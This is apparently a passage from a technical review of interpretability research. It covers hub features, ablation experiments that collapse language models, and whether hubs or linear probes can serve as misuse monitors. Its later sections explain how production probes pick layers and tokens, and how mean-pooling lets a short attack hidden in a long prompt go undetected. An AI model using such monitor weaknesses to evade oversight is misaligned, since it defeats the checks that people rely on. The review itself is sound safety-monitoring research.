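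A feature that works mainly by directing attention would therefore have a low fan-out in a standard attribution graph. Adding these effects to the count isn't simple, because each contribution belongs to a pair of features and a particular head, so it's unclear whether both features should get an edge and what those edges should connect to. In the new method, Kamath and colleagues also replaced transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream, so edges through the MLP are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt in question.

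*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) defines hubs entirely by attention. It uses the weights, without any text, to calculate how much attention each SAE feature would pay to every other feature in the next layer, as though each feature were a separate token. A feature is a "key hub" if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it an average of more than 25% of their attention.

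They then tested the hubs by ablating them in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They paired each hub with a control feature of similar size that was active at the same position in the same prompt. Removing the hub typically changed attention to that position 9 to 37 times as much as removing the control did, and the hub had the larger effect in 88 to 98% of pairs. This is good evidence that hubs identified from the weights affect attention.

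A key hub needs strong connections to at least ten of the thousands of features in a dictionary, and it usually has that many in only a few heads. This makes it very different from a Geneformer hub, which affects more than a thousand features. Liu and Deng tested each hub on the prompt that activated it most, so their ratios may be larger than the effects on ordinary text. They report that the distribution of hubs across layers stays similar when the threshold falls from 25% to 5%, but this doesn't show that the same features remain the leading hubs.

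### Transcoders trained to have few connections

Researchers can train a transcoder to have only a few connections, instead of deciding afterwards which ones to ignore. Turner and colleagues describe cross-layer transcoders that learn a mask over their virtual weights. The mask switches most of the weights off, so each feature depends on a small number of earlier ones. The same pairs of features are then connected on every input, and researchers can count a feature's connections without choosing a threshold.

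Researchers still have to make a choice like the threshold, though, when they set the strength of the penalty on the mask during training. A stronger penalty leaves fewer connections, and the resulting graph reproduces the model less accurately. The hubs in such a transcoder belong to a substitute network, so researchers still have to show that the original model depends on the same features. Turner and colleagues cite a warning from related work on transformers trained with mostly zero weights that the circuits extracted from them were small and easy to interpret, but could be unfaithful to the model's actual computation.

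Sparse training could also hide hubs. If the penalty discourages giving one broad feature hundreds of connections, training may split that feature into several narrower ones. Comparing the most connected features across several penalty strengths would show whether this happens.

### A checklist for a credible hub claim

High connectivity is a fact about the model to the extent that it survives a change of tool. Kendiukhov's exhaustive study avoids one common weakness, because it traced every feature in the layer that was active on at least 0.1% of inputs. But its ranking comes from one dictionary, one threshold and one type of cell. A researcher who claims that a feature is a hub of a model should be able to meet these conditions:

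1. Define an edge, and show that the feature stays near the top of the ranking at several thresholds.
2. Compare it with features in the same layer, or divide its count by the number of features it could have reached.
3. Trace all features or a random sample of them, and repeat the count on different kinds of input.
4. Subtract random directions of the same size from the residual stream, and show that the feature has more edges than they do.
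5. Retrain the dictionary with other seeds and another selection rule, and look for a matching group of features as well as a single match.
6. Measure the feature's influence on attention patterns, or limit the claim to effects that don't involve them.
7. Ablate the feature in the original model, and check that its edges correspond to changes in the model's output as well as in the SAE's features.

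## What happens when a model's hubs are removed

A ranking of hubs is useful only if the model depends on the top-ranked units, which researchers usually test by ablation, or switching units off. In the January 2026 version of their study, Zheng and colleagues found that switching off 1% of the units in one layer ruined a language model's exam results if those units were hubs, but hardly mattered if they were chosen at random. This resembles the attacks on scale-free networks, but it is harder to interpret because other researchers have caused equally drastic failures by removing a few units that they didn't choose for their connections.

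### Stable hubs and a 1% removal

Zheng and colleagues built correlation graphs that linked units in the same layer when their activity rose and fell together. They averaged these graphs over many texts for two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and picked the 50 units with the highest degree as hubs. They then checked how often each hub also ranked in the top 50 in the graph of a single text. Nearly 40 of the 50 did so in every text. In the smaller model, a random unit would make the top 50 about 6% of the time.

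The removal test used five Qwen2.5 models. In each model, 1% of the units in a middle layer were held at zero for every token. Accuracy was then measured on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. Removing random units lowered accuracy by less than 1%, removing the most active units lowered it by at least 20%, and removing hubs lowered it the most in every model.

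| Model | Drop in accuracy without hubs | Starting accuracy, if the drop is relative and leaves 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45.4% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.5% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8% | 83% |

The paper doesn't specify the unit of these drops, but another of its experiments makes it fairly clear that they are shares of the original score rather than percentage points. Removing the least connected quarter of the units in the 1.5B model lowered accuracy by 11.73% and left it just over 51%. If that drop is in points, the model started at about 63%, and losing 57.5 points when the hubs are removed would leave it near 5%, far worse than guessing. If the drop is relative, the model started at about 58%, and removing the hubs would leave it at about 25%.

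The drops are therefore almost certainly relative, and the models probably all ended up guessing. The starting scores this would imply, shown in the last column of the table, are plausible for models of these sizes. The larger drops in larger models are then only weak evidence that larger models depend more on hubs, because a model that starts with a higher score loses a larger share of it when it falls to guessing.

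Degree predicts importance in these tests. Zheng and colleagues removed a quarter of the 1.5B model's units. Accuracy was 51% when they removed the least connected units, and 30% when they chose units using an established pruning method that takes activity into account.

### What the removed units are

Zheng and colleagues use "neurons" to mean entries in the hidden state, a layer's residual-stream vector. They removed about nine of the 896 per layer in the smallest model and about 51 of the 5,120 in the 14B model.

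An entry of this vector differs from an SAE or transcoder feature, whose direction usually spreads over many entries. Each entry also belongs to many features. In the earlier example with a three-entry residual stream, feature P contributed 6 to feature R. Zeroing the third entry would lower that contribution to 2 and disturb every other feature that uses it. Removing nine entries can therefore damage thousands of features slightly, which is very different from removing nine features.

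A high degree in this graph isn't a high fan-out either, because entries in the same layer's vector don't feed into one another.

### Hubs in models that process images

He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, applied the method to models that answer questions about images. For each input, they zeroed the 1% of units with the highest degree in one layer of InternVL3-1B or Qwen2.5-VL-3B. This reduced accuracy more than zeroing the most active units or random ones did.

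They also scaled one hub in InternVL3-1B and five in Qwen2.5-VL-3B up or down without removing them. Even small changes substantially reduced accuracy at recognising colours and counting objects, and raising a hub's activity did about as much harm as lowering it. These hubs seem to work only within a narrow range of activity. An engineer who turned one down to suppress a behaviour could break the model before finding a useful setting.

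In another experiment, the researchers overwrote the activity of one unit in a strongly correlated pair. Copying in its partner's activity did little harm and sometimes slightly improved accuracy. Random values did moderate harm, and the partner's activity with its sign reversed did the most. Losing whatever was unique to the first unit apparently mattered little, as long as the two units' activity still rose and fell together. A unit can be highly sensitive to interference while carrying little information that its partner lacks.

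### Massive activations and attention sinks

Without drawing a graph, researchers discovered why some entries of the hidden state are essential. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes massive activations, which are entries at least a thousand times larger than typical. They occur on a few tokens, most often the one that marks the start of the text, and hardly depend on the text's content.

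The same marker is often an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention despite having little meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to attend to something. If it copies almost nothing from the token it attends to, it barely changes the rest of the computation.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the connection in LLaMA3 8B, where the first layer's MLP creates the massive activation. They deleted only what that MLP adds to the opening marker. Normally, 85 to 100% of heads in the affected layers give the marker at least 30% of their attention on average, but after the deletion none did. The marker's vector normally grows to about a hundred times the length of other tokens' vectors, but after the deletion it stayed within about twice their length. Some other models, such as Pythia 410M, build up massive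 activations in several stages, and removing one stage only partly reduced the effects they measured.

These results concern the model's internal organisation, but Hengyu Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, also measured the damage to predictions. Li held the three entries with the largest massive activations at zero or at their median value throughout each of three models. In Llama-3-8B, average attention to the opening marker fell from 67.5% to 4.9%, while attention to the current and previous tokens barely changed. Doing the same to three random entries had almost no effect.

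The intervention also destroyed the model's ability to predict text, so its effects were not limited to attention sinks. Across the three models, average prediction error rose from 3.2–3.8 nats to 8.3–14.1 nats. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce an error below 12 nats. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, predictions collapsed even though the attention sinks survived, so losing the sinks can't explain the damage in those models. The test used only eight sequences, but the differences are very large.

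*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that massive activations and attention sinks have different functions and occur together largely because of the design of modern models. Massive activations act almost like fixed parameters, whereas sinks adjust the output of individual attention heads.

Some of the damage may also come from the way these models rescale each token's vector before passing it to an attention layer or MLP. Removing an entry a thousand times larger than the rest makes all the remaining entries much larger after rescaling, so the next layer receives an input unlike any it received in training. This could cause damage even if the removed entry contained no information about the text.

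Complete removal can also be a poor guide to the effect of a smaller change. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that eliminating attention sinks consistently worsened performance, but moderately weakening them improved it.

### Single weights and small groups of neurons

Removing a single parameter can break a model. Yu and colleagues traced massive activations back to what they called super weights, individual parameters whose removal raises perplexity by orders of magnitude. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, so lower is better. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal in five models, using the locations Yu and colleagues published. They also tested the models on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

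| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08, infinite | 80.3%, 25.6% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09, 47,951 | 60.6%, 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59, 42,024 | 73.3%, 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44, infinite | 80.8%, 25.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48, 3,543 | 81.9%, 34.3% |

After hubs were removed, OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam but could no longer predict ordinary text. Choosing the most likely of four given answers is easier than writing a sentence, so an exam score alone can understate the damage.

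Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the two largest weights of the relevant kind in each of five other models, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues found theirs by looking for spikes in activity, not for large weights. In OLMo-1B, nine weight positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples. Like the correlation hubs, these positions hardly depend on the input.

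The weights that the model can't do without turned out to be poor ones to train. Training only the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo-1B lowered its accuracy on ARC-Easy to about 26%, while training the same number of random weights in the MLP output layers raised it to 64.2%. Training differs from steering, but in both cases a unit can be important to the model without being a good place to intervene.

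Removing a few neurons can also make a model collapse. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models and found that masking three neurons made one with 72 billion parameters collapse on every kind of task. The damage came abruptly as the researchers masked more neurons. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that the image model LLaVA-1.5-7b produced only end-of-text markers after losing five neurons, and that this happened with all ten kinds of object tested. Models of similar size can differ greatly in how fragile they are. InstructBLIP, which also has about 7 billion parameters, collapsed only after losing at least 1,200 neurons.

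In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a technique from brain imaging to find groups of neurons that are active together. Masking certain groups, typically less than 2% of neurons, significantly impaired the models. The researchers could also match the original performance with less than a tenth of the MLP neurons if they kept the right ones.

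### Whether correlation hubs are the same outliers

Correlation hubs and massive activations both involve a few entries of the hidden state and persist across inputs, and removing either can reduce a model to guessing. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor He and colleagues checked whether their hubs are the entries with massive activations.

Their method of calculating correlation makes an overlap likely. Suppose a text has 500 tokens. Entry X has the value 3,000 on the first token and varies randomly by about 1 on the rest. Many other entries have the value 20 on the first token and vary randomly by about 1 on the rest, independently of X and of one another. The extreme values on the first token dominate the calculation, so X has a correlation of about 0.67 with each of the other entries, while they have a correlation of only about 0.44 with one another. X is therefore the biggest hub in the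 graph, although its activity is unrelated to theirs on 499 of the 500 tokens.

Zheng and colleagues' formula includes the first token. If their models have massive activations there, as many models do, those entries would tend to rank highly by degree. Recalculating the graphs without the first token and other outlier tokens would show how many of the hubs remain.

In both studies, removing the units with the highest degree did more damage than removing the most active ones, so the two lists can't be identical. Some hubs may matter for reasons other than how active they are. But based on the damage figures alone, the lists could still share the few units whose removal does most of the damage.

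### When a unit is necessary but doesn't control a behaviour

All these experiments show that a model needs certain units to work, but not that those units determine which of several things the model does. If a language model loses the ability to form sentences, it can no longer give fraud advice, but it can't write a recipe either. A safety test that counts only harmful answers can hide this problem, because a broken model would get a perfect score.

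MMLU covers subjects from mathematics to law, and the average score after hub removal was probably close to guessing, so scores on most subjects must have fallen together. The hubs pass a weak form of the first test for a chokepoint, since the exam answers depend on them, but any component whose loss breaks the whole model would also pass.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, ablated both general and specific SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. In preliminary experiments, ablating features active on more than 1% of tokens made the output incoherent in both grammar and meaning. They mention this as a limitation, without giving figures, and suggest that such features have important functions that nobody has yet explained. They selected these features by how often the features were active, not by their connections.

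The researchers excluded those features from their main experiments and grouped the remaining ones by correlated activity. One group represented China. When asked for China's capital, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After the researchers ablated the China group, the model's top answers were still capitals, but of other countries (Madrid, Warsaw and Rome). When they instead ablated the group for capital cities, the most likely next word was "the", followed by "China" and "Beijing".

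The researchers also tested the model on other tasks. After they ablated groups related to countries, it still scored 100% on transforming verbs and 93% on translating words. Ablating groups related to verbs did broader harm, lowering accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation. Groups that look specific can therefore have wide effects, which researchers can detect only by testing several tasks.

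### Controls for size, position and task

The random units in the hub experiments are a weak control because most of them probably have ordinary activity. A better control would pair each hub with a poorly connected unit in the same layer that has similar average and peak activity. Liu and Deng used a comparable design for their attention hubs. A massive activation may have no such match, but researchers could subtract a random vector of the same size instead, as in the control for edge counts. If this did as much damage as removing the hub, the activation's size would be enough to explain the collapse.

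As with edge counts, comparisons should stay within one layer, because critical units can be concentrated at particular depths. For example, three of LLaVA's five critical neurons are in layer 1 and the other two are in layer 30. Zheng and colleagues and He and colleagues appear to compare units within one layer.

Another control would replace a hub's value with its average at that token position across many texts, instead of with zero. This keeps any constant level the model relies on and removes only the variation between texts. If the model still worked normally, it would be using the hub as a fixed background value, and the variation that a monitor could read would have little influence on the model's behavior. If the model still failed, the variation would matter, but researchers would need separate scores for each task to find out what it affects.

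Those scores should cover harmful behaviour, ordinary tasks and plain-text prediction. Partial ablations would be more informative than complete ones, since every score is low once a model has collapsed.

Zheng and colleagues came closer to this in one experiment, where they held individual units in Qwen2.5-0.5B at fixed values between −2 and 2 and compared the effects on different subjects. Changing unit 894 in layer 12 altered the model's answers 3.57 times as much in STEM subjects as in the social sciences. They chose this unit because of that difference, not because of its degree, and the difference may be smaller on new questions. Repeating the experiment on hubs and on other units of matching size would show whether any hub has such an uneven effect or whether disturbing a hub harms all subjects about equally.

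## What a hub's activity tells a monitor

Ablation can show that a model needs a hub, but a monitor only reads the hub's activity. This helps only if that activity differs between inputs that should raise an alarm and other inputs. Critics expect little difference. Some researchers assume the same, so they set aside units that are active or influential almost everywhere when they look for units with specific meanings. Others have studied what such units track, and one group has examined a hub that an AI agent uses to handle its memories. The evidence is indirect because none of these researchers built an alarm that reads only hubs.

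### Always-on neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

Shilov and colleagues were looking for small groups of neurons that do the same job on many prompts. For each of ten million prompts, they gave every MLP neuron a score at the final token:

score = | activation × rate at which log p changes with that activation |

Here p is the probability of the model's most likely next token, so the score estimates how much log p would change if the neuron's activation went to zero. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. A layer has 14,336 neurons, so the average neuron is in the top five on about 0.03% of prompts. The always-on neurons were in the top five on more than 20% of prompts, nearly 600 times as often.

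To correct for how often each neuron makes the top five, the researchers scored each pair by how many standard deviations its number of shared prompts was above the number expected by chance. Suppose neuron X makes the top five on 3 million of the ten million prompts and neuron Y on 10,000. By chance they would share 3,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 46, so if they share 3,050, the pair scores about 1. Two neurons that each make the top five on 10,000 prompts would share only 10 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3, so if they share 500, the pair scores about 155. By raw count, the link between X and Y would be six times as strong as the link between the other two neurons. Shilov and colleagues kept only links that scored at least 8, which excludes the link between X and Y.

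They then used a standard algorithm to divide the graph into densely linked groups, which they call communities, and removed the 17 always-on neurons from them. Removing these neurons makes sense if the aim is to tell computations apart, since a neuron that matters to a fifth of all predictions is little help in identifying which computation is under way. But the researchers chose this rule in advance and didn't test what the 17 neurons represent. These neurons' activity levels could still differ between kinds of prompt, even if the neurons are nearly always influential.

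The model may also need the always-on neurons. When Shilov and colleagues tested whether a community could preserve a prediction by itself, they left these neurons running too. In the "an" test, the median KL divergence was 3.15 when only the four always-on MLP neurons ran in the tested layers, compared with 0.053 when the six "an" neurons ran as well. The four aren't enough to preserve the prediction, but there was no run with only the six "an" neurons, so we can't tell how much the four contribute.

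The communities can be very specific. The full "an" community passed the researchers' tests on 20,339 new prompts, and 99.7% of these ended with the article "an". Passing meant that ablation changed the prediction in the expected way, so the 99.7% does not measure how accurate an alarm that reads the neurons would be. Communities accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for shuffled groups. Most of the functions the researchers identified involve common phrases, formatting, grammar and the suppression of particular words. Topic-related communities covered only 3% of the prompts that the classified communities explained.

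Another of their experiments shows why activity alone can mislead a monitor. They compared several ways of choosing neurons for the graph, using one million prompts. Their influence score produced communities that covered 9.9% of prompts. When they chose neurons by activation size alone, coverage fell to 2.7%, slightly below the 2.9% for shuffled groups. A neuron can be highly active without having much effect on the next token. Measuring influence takes more computation than reading activations because it requires a backward pass through the model to calculate the rates of change.

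These results also don't settle whether hubs are informative, because always-on neurons aren't necessarily hubs. Shilov and colleagues selected the 17 neurons by how often they influence a prediction, and the popularity correction removes many of the links that would make them hubs in a raw link count.

### Filtering by frequency or by contrast

Deng and colleagues exclude frequent features even more strictly, leaving out any that are active on more than 1% of tokens. The groups they found among the remaining features were fairly stable. For example, the main group for China was identical whether the prompt asked about the country's capital or its currency. The remaining features seem to be enough to identify concepts like these. Deception or an attempt to evade oversight may be harder to capture this way, because such behaviour can occur in a conversation about anything.

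Winnicki and colleagues instead filtered features by how much their activity differed between textbooks. A frequently active feature can pass this kind of filter if its activity differs enough between subjects.

They also set a separate threshold for each feature, based on that feature's usual range. With a suitable threshold, a hub that is always active would count as present only in sentences where it is unusually strong.

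Their graph of features that appear together is also corrected for how often each feature appears. The strength of a link is the number of passages in which both features appear, divided by the number in which at least one does. If a general feature appears in 9,000 of 10,000 passages and a specific one appears in 100 of those 9,000, their link has a strength of only 100/9,000, or about 0.01. Two specific features that appear in 100 passages each and share 60 have a link of 60/140, or about 0.43.

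The resulting graph reproduced the textbook's organisation, with features from the same chapter close together. The filter had already favoured features concentrated in particular chapters, which weakens this evidence, as Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge. The method also requires texts on the subject of interest, so a safety monitor would need examples of the harmful behaviour, which a search for hubs doesn't require.

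### What densely active features track

How strongly a densely active feature activates can carry information, as it did for the pair that tracked Gemma 2 2B's uncertainty. Some of these signals also recur across SAEs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined the most frequently active features in several SAEs trained in different ways on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and reported that the top two were always the same. One, active on about 40% of tokens, became stronger later in a text, and the other, active on about 35%, was stronger near the beginning.

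Sun and colleagues sorted the densely active features in Gemma 2 2B by what they track. The main types are common at different depths in the model's 26 layers.

| What the activity tracks | Where such features are common |
|---|---|
| Whether the current word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | First few layers |
| Distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph | Before layer 10 |
| Distance from the start of the whole text | Throughout the model |
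| Which of the main ideas in this text is current | Middle layers |
| How uncertain the model is about the next token | Near the output |
| The first letter of the next token | Last layer |

The letter features are surprisingly precise for units that are active so often. One was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. But this precision has no obvious use in detecting harm. Only the features for ideas and uncertainty look promising, and the idea features change meaning from text to text. An engineer who wants to use densely active features would need to check what each one tracks at its depth in the model, which can't be inferred from frequency alone.

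Some features may be densely active because the SAE was badly trained. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes an SAE for a Pythia model in which 10.18% of the features were active more than 90% of the time, the most extreme case among the SAEs it evaluated. By comparison, Sun and colleagues' figures for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B imply that less than 1% of features were active on more than 10% of tokens.

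A feature's label can fail to show how often the feature activates, or where. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found a family of features active on more than 90% of tokens, including one whose label is about symbols and formatting in programming languages. It also found that a feature labelled "monetary values and financial information" had an activation of 156 on the marker that opens every text. Nothing comes before this marker, so a model that reads from left to right computes the same activations there whatever the text says. An alarm based on the feature's highest activation in the prompt could therefore go off every time, unless it ignored the marker. Raising the feature still steered the model's output towards its labelled subject in many cases, so a feature can be usable for steering even when its peak activation is useless for monitoring.

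These studies use very different cutoffs, from 1% to 90% of tokens, and Shilov and colleagues measure influence on predictions instead of activity. A finding about one group of "always-on" units may therefore not apply to another.

### Labels on Geneformer's hubs

In Geneformer, the most connected features are no harder to label than the rest. Eight of the top 20 hubs (40%) have no label, compared with 46% of all 4,065 features that Kendiukhov traced. That is a difference of about one hub, which could easily be due to chance.

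The eight unlabelled hubs have only 39% of the top 20 hubs' edges, which doesn't support Kendiukhov's conclusion that unlabelled hubs dominate the graph. A search limited to labelled features would miss these hubs, but it would also miss a similar share of ordinary features.

A label is also weak evidence that a feature would be useful in a monitor. Kendiukhov took the 50 genes that best matched each feature's decoder vector and checked whether any known biological pathway contained unusually many of them. Some of the resulting labels are narrow, such as "G2/M Transition", a step in cell division. Others, such as "Organelle Organization" and "Protein Modification", could apply to much of what a cell does. The fifth most connected feature has the label "Herpes simplex infection", although the model was processing leukaemia cells. That label probably came from genes that also take part in other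 processes.

A better test would compare how often and how strongly each hub is active in different kinds of cell. The published table of hubs gives only their edge counts and labels, and labels can be unreliable even for ordinary concepts. In Gemma, Deng and colleagues found that none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a feature description mentioning Spain, while some groups for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland.

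### A hub in an agent's memory

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what a hub carries. It studies mem0, open-source software that lets a language model keep notes between conversations. Mem0 calls the model separately for three jobs. The Write call extracts facts about the user, the Manage call decides whether to add, update or delete a fact or leave it unchanged, and the Read call answers a question from retrieved facts.

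Mao and colleagues traced 200 attribution graphs for each job in each of four Qwen-3 models. In the model with 8 billion parameters, Write and Read shared a cluster of about ten features near layer 34 of 36. They call this cluster a hub because its features recur across graphs. They didn't count its outgoing edges, so it may not have unusually many.

The hub appeared in 45 of 60 Write graphs held out for testing, and connected to 96 different kinds of content word in them. Its presence is therefore weak evidence of which fact the model is handling. It may indicate the kind of job, because the hub's leading feature never appeared among the main features for Manage. But in another memory system, A-MEM, the same feature ranked in the top five for all three jobs. A-MEM's Manage call also rewrites the text of stored notes, so the feature seems to accompany work on content rather than any particular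 stage.

The Read call depends on the hub. Ablating the hub lowered the probability of the model's answer about 47 times as much as ablating a random feature in the same layer. The ratio is so large partly because ablating random features has almost no effect. In a related test, ablating the ten main Read features lowered the probability of the answer by 15 percentage points on average, while ablating random features lowered it by 0.8 points.

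Ablating a hub could have a large effect even if the hub only supplies a constant background value. To test whether its variation between inputs matters, Mao and colleagues copied the activations of ten hub features from a donor prompt into an unrelated prompt, at the last token. When both were Read prompts, this changed the top answer in 110 of 200 cases and lowered the probability of the original answer by 47 percentage points on average. The new answer was never the donor prompt's answer. For example, copying activations from a prompt asking what car the user drove into one asking where the user was going on holiday might stop the model from answering "Hawaii", but wouldn't make it answer "Honda".

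The researchers conclude that the hub holds a state specific to each input but not the answer. This is evidence against the hub being only a background value. It also limits what a monitor could learn, because the transplant shows that the hub's activity has to suit the rest of the prompt but doesn't show what that activity means. For example, a monitor looking for a particular stored secret might learn nothing from the hub.

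The control for this test is weak. Transplants of other features from the same layers changed no answers, but the researchers chose those features by shifting the hub features' index numbers. Most features are inactive on any given input, so many of these transplants may have replaced zero with zero. A stricter control would transplant ten features that are as active as the hub features but rarely recur.

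The result also depends on the model and the direction of the transplant. The same transplant changed none of the 200 answers in the 4-billion-parameter model and only 10 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Mao and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's hub isn't yet sensitive to content, and that the larger model spreads the work over too many features for changing ten to have much effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, copying from Read to Write changed 185 of 200 predictions, but copying from Write to Read changed only 20.

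In another experiment, researchers calculated how the hub's average activity changes when a prompt includes stored memories, and how it changes when the same facts appear as ordinary context. The two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Two random halves of the memory prompts had a similarity of 0.94, so the way a prompt presents facts affects the hub's activity. In principle, a probe on the hub could detect whether an answer draws on stored memory.

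It is less clear that this direction measures how much the model relies on memory. If it does, adding the direction to the hub's activity should make the model follow a stored fact over its own knowledge. In the 8-billion-parameter model, doing so shifted the preference slightly towards the stored fact in one test (+0.10) and strongly away from it in another (−2.30).

### Diagnosing which memory step failed

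Mao and colleagues also used internal features to find out why an agent had given a wrong answer. The fact may never have reached the memory, a later update may have corrupted it, or the model may have misread it. The final answer can look equally fluent in all three cases. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the agent on questions with known answers and keep the ones it gets badly wrong.
2. Rebuild the final Read prompt, including the facts that the agent had retrieved, and record the probability of the model's top answer token.
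3. Ablate a bank of 30 features associated with Write, and record how far that probability falls.
4. Restore those features, then do the same with the Manage bank and the Read bank.
5. Blame the step whose bank caused the largest fall.

Suppose the top token starts with a probability of 0.60. It falls to 0.52 without the Write bank, 0.31 without the Manage bank and 0.45 without the Read bank. The method would attribute the token to the Manage bank.

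On 193 failures of the 8-billion-parameter model, this method identified the failed step 76.2% of the time. A DeepSeek model that read the full record of the agent's run achieved 73.1%. A probe, a small classifier trained on internal activations, achieved 67.4%, even though it was trained on examples with the failed step labelled. The new method needs no labelled failures, but it does need examples of each job done correctly, which the researchers used to build the feature banks.

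The method got 147 of the 193 cases right, against 141 for the model judge. That lead is small, and with so few cases the method's accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The correct labels are also uncertain, because the researchers used a language model to help assign them, and it agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 100 failures.

The published comparison may have scored the simple baselines on a different set of failures from the model judge and the probe. Mao and colleagues report that always guessing the most common type of failure gives 51.0% accuracy, but Read failures, the most common type, make up only 79 of the 193 cases, or 41%. No whole number of correct answers out of 193 gives 51.0%, while 99 out of 194 does. The other simple baselines also fit a total of 194, whereas the scores for the model judge and the probe fit 193.

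The method was less accurate with other model sizes and other questions. Accuracy was 57.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 70.4% for the 14-billion-parameter one. On two other collections of questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's feature banks were 68.3% and 72.5% accurate without any changes. That transfer is some evidence that the features reflect the memory steps and not just one set of questions.

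The method can explain a failure but not detect one, because it starts from answers already known to be wrong. It also has to rerun the model with features removed, whereas an ordinary monitor reads activity as the model runs. Mao and colleagues suggest applying it to logged failures, where the errors are already known and the model can be rerun afterwards.

The method's accuracy also doesn't show that the hub is informative, because the method compares whole banks of features. The Write bank has ten features from each of three groups of layers, and only one of those groups includes the hub. If a hub feature is in both the Write and Read banks, removing it lowers the probability equally in both tests, so it does little to distinguish the two failures. The distinction must come mainly from features the banks don't share. In a separate comparison of the 30 most recurrent features for each job,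 Write and Read had only six in common.

The researchers could measure the hub's contribution with a simple experiment. They could run the diagnosis with the hub features removed from every bank, then train one probe on only the hub features and another on the same number of ordinary features from the same layers. If removing the hub features barely lowered the 76.2% and the hub probe did no better than the other probe, the hub would add little to this diagnosis, even if the Read call depends heavily on it.

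## Where working probes read a model

Engineers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have built probes that check traffic to their models for misuse, and they chose where in the model to read without mapping the connections between its features. They collected labelled examples, tried several ways of reading the model's activity and kept the ones that made the fewest errors. A monitor based on highly connected features would have to match those results.

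### How a linear probe combines weak signals

To train a linear probe, engineers run the model on texts labelled harmful or harmless and save an activation vector x for each one. The probe gives every entry of the vector a weight and computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of harm. Training adjusts the probe's weights and the constant b so that p is high on harmful texts and low on harmless ones. It does not change the model. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

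Because a probe gives every entry a weight, it can combine many features that are each only weakly informative. Suppose 100 features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and each is on average 0.3 higher on harmful texts. With a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, a single feature catches only about 2% of harmful texts. A probe that adds up all 100 catches about 75% at the same false-alarm rate, because the average difference grows to 30 while the standard deviation grows only to 10. The gain is smaller if the features tend to rise and fall together.

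Reading the whole vector adds very little computation, because the model has already produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives the example of a probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 entries per layer. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Since a monitor can read the whole vector that an SAE extracts its features from, there is much less practical reason to watch only hubs.

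### Which layers to read

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses probes that read the layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, chosen by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues built a probe that reads the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one long vector. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, and every version that read fewer layers missed more.

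Ranking features by raw fan-out would tend to favour early layers, as it did in Geneformer, but none of these teams chose to probe only the early layers.

Probing one layer can be enough because the later layers compute everything from the residual stream at that depth. Taken over all tokens, the residual stream is therefore a complete vertex cut, so a probe that reads all of it covers every path through the model without anyone having to find special features. The probe can still fail if the model hasn't yet computed the relevant information, or represents it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. This may be why reading several layers helps.

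### Which tokens to read

The model produces a vector for every token, so engineers also have to decide how to combine the token scores into one. Averaging them works badly when a short attack is hidden in a long prompt. If 50 harmful tokens score +8 and the other 899,950 tokens score −1, the average is −0.9995, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

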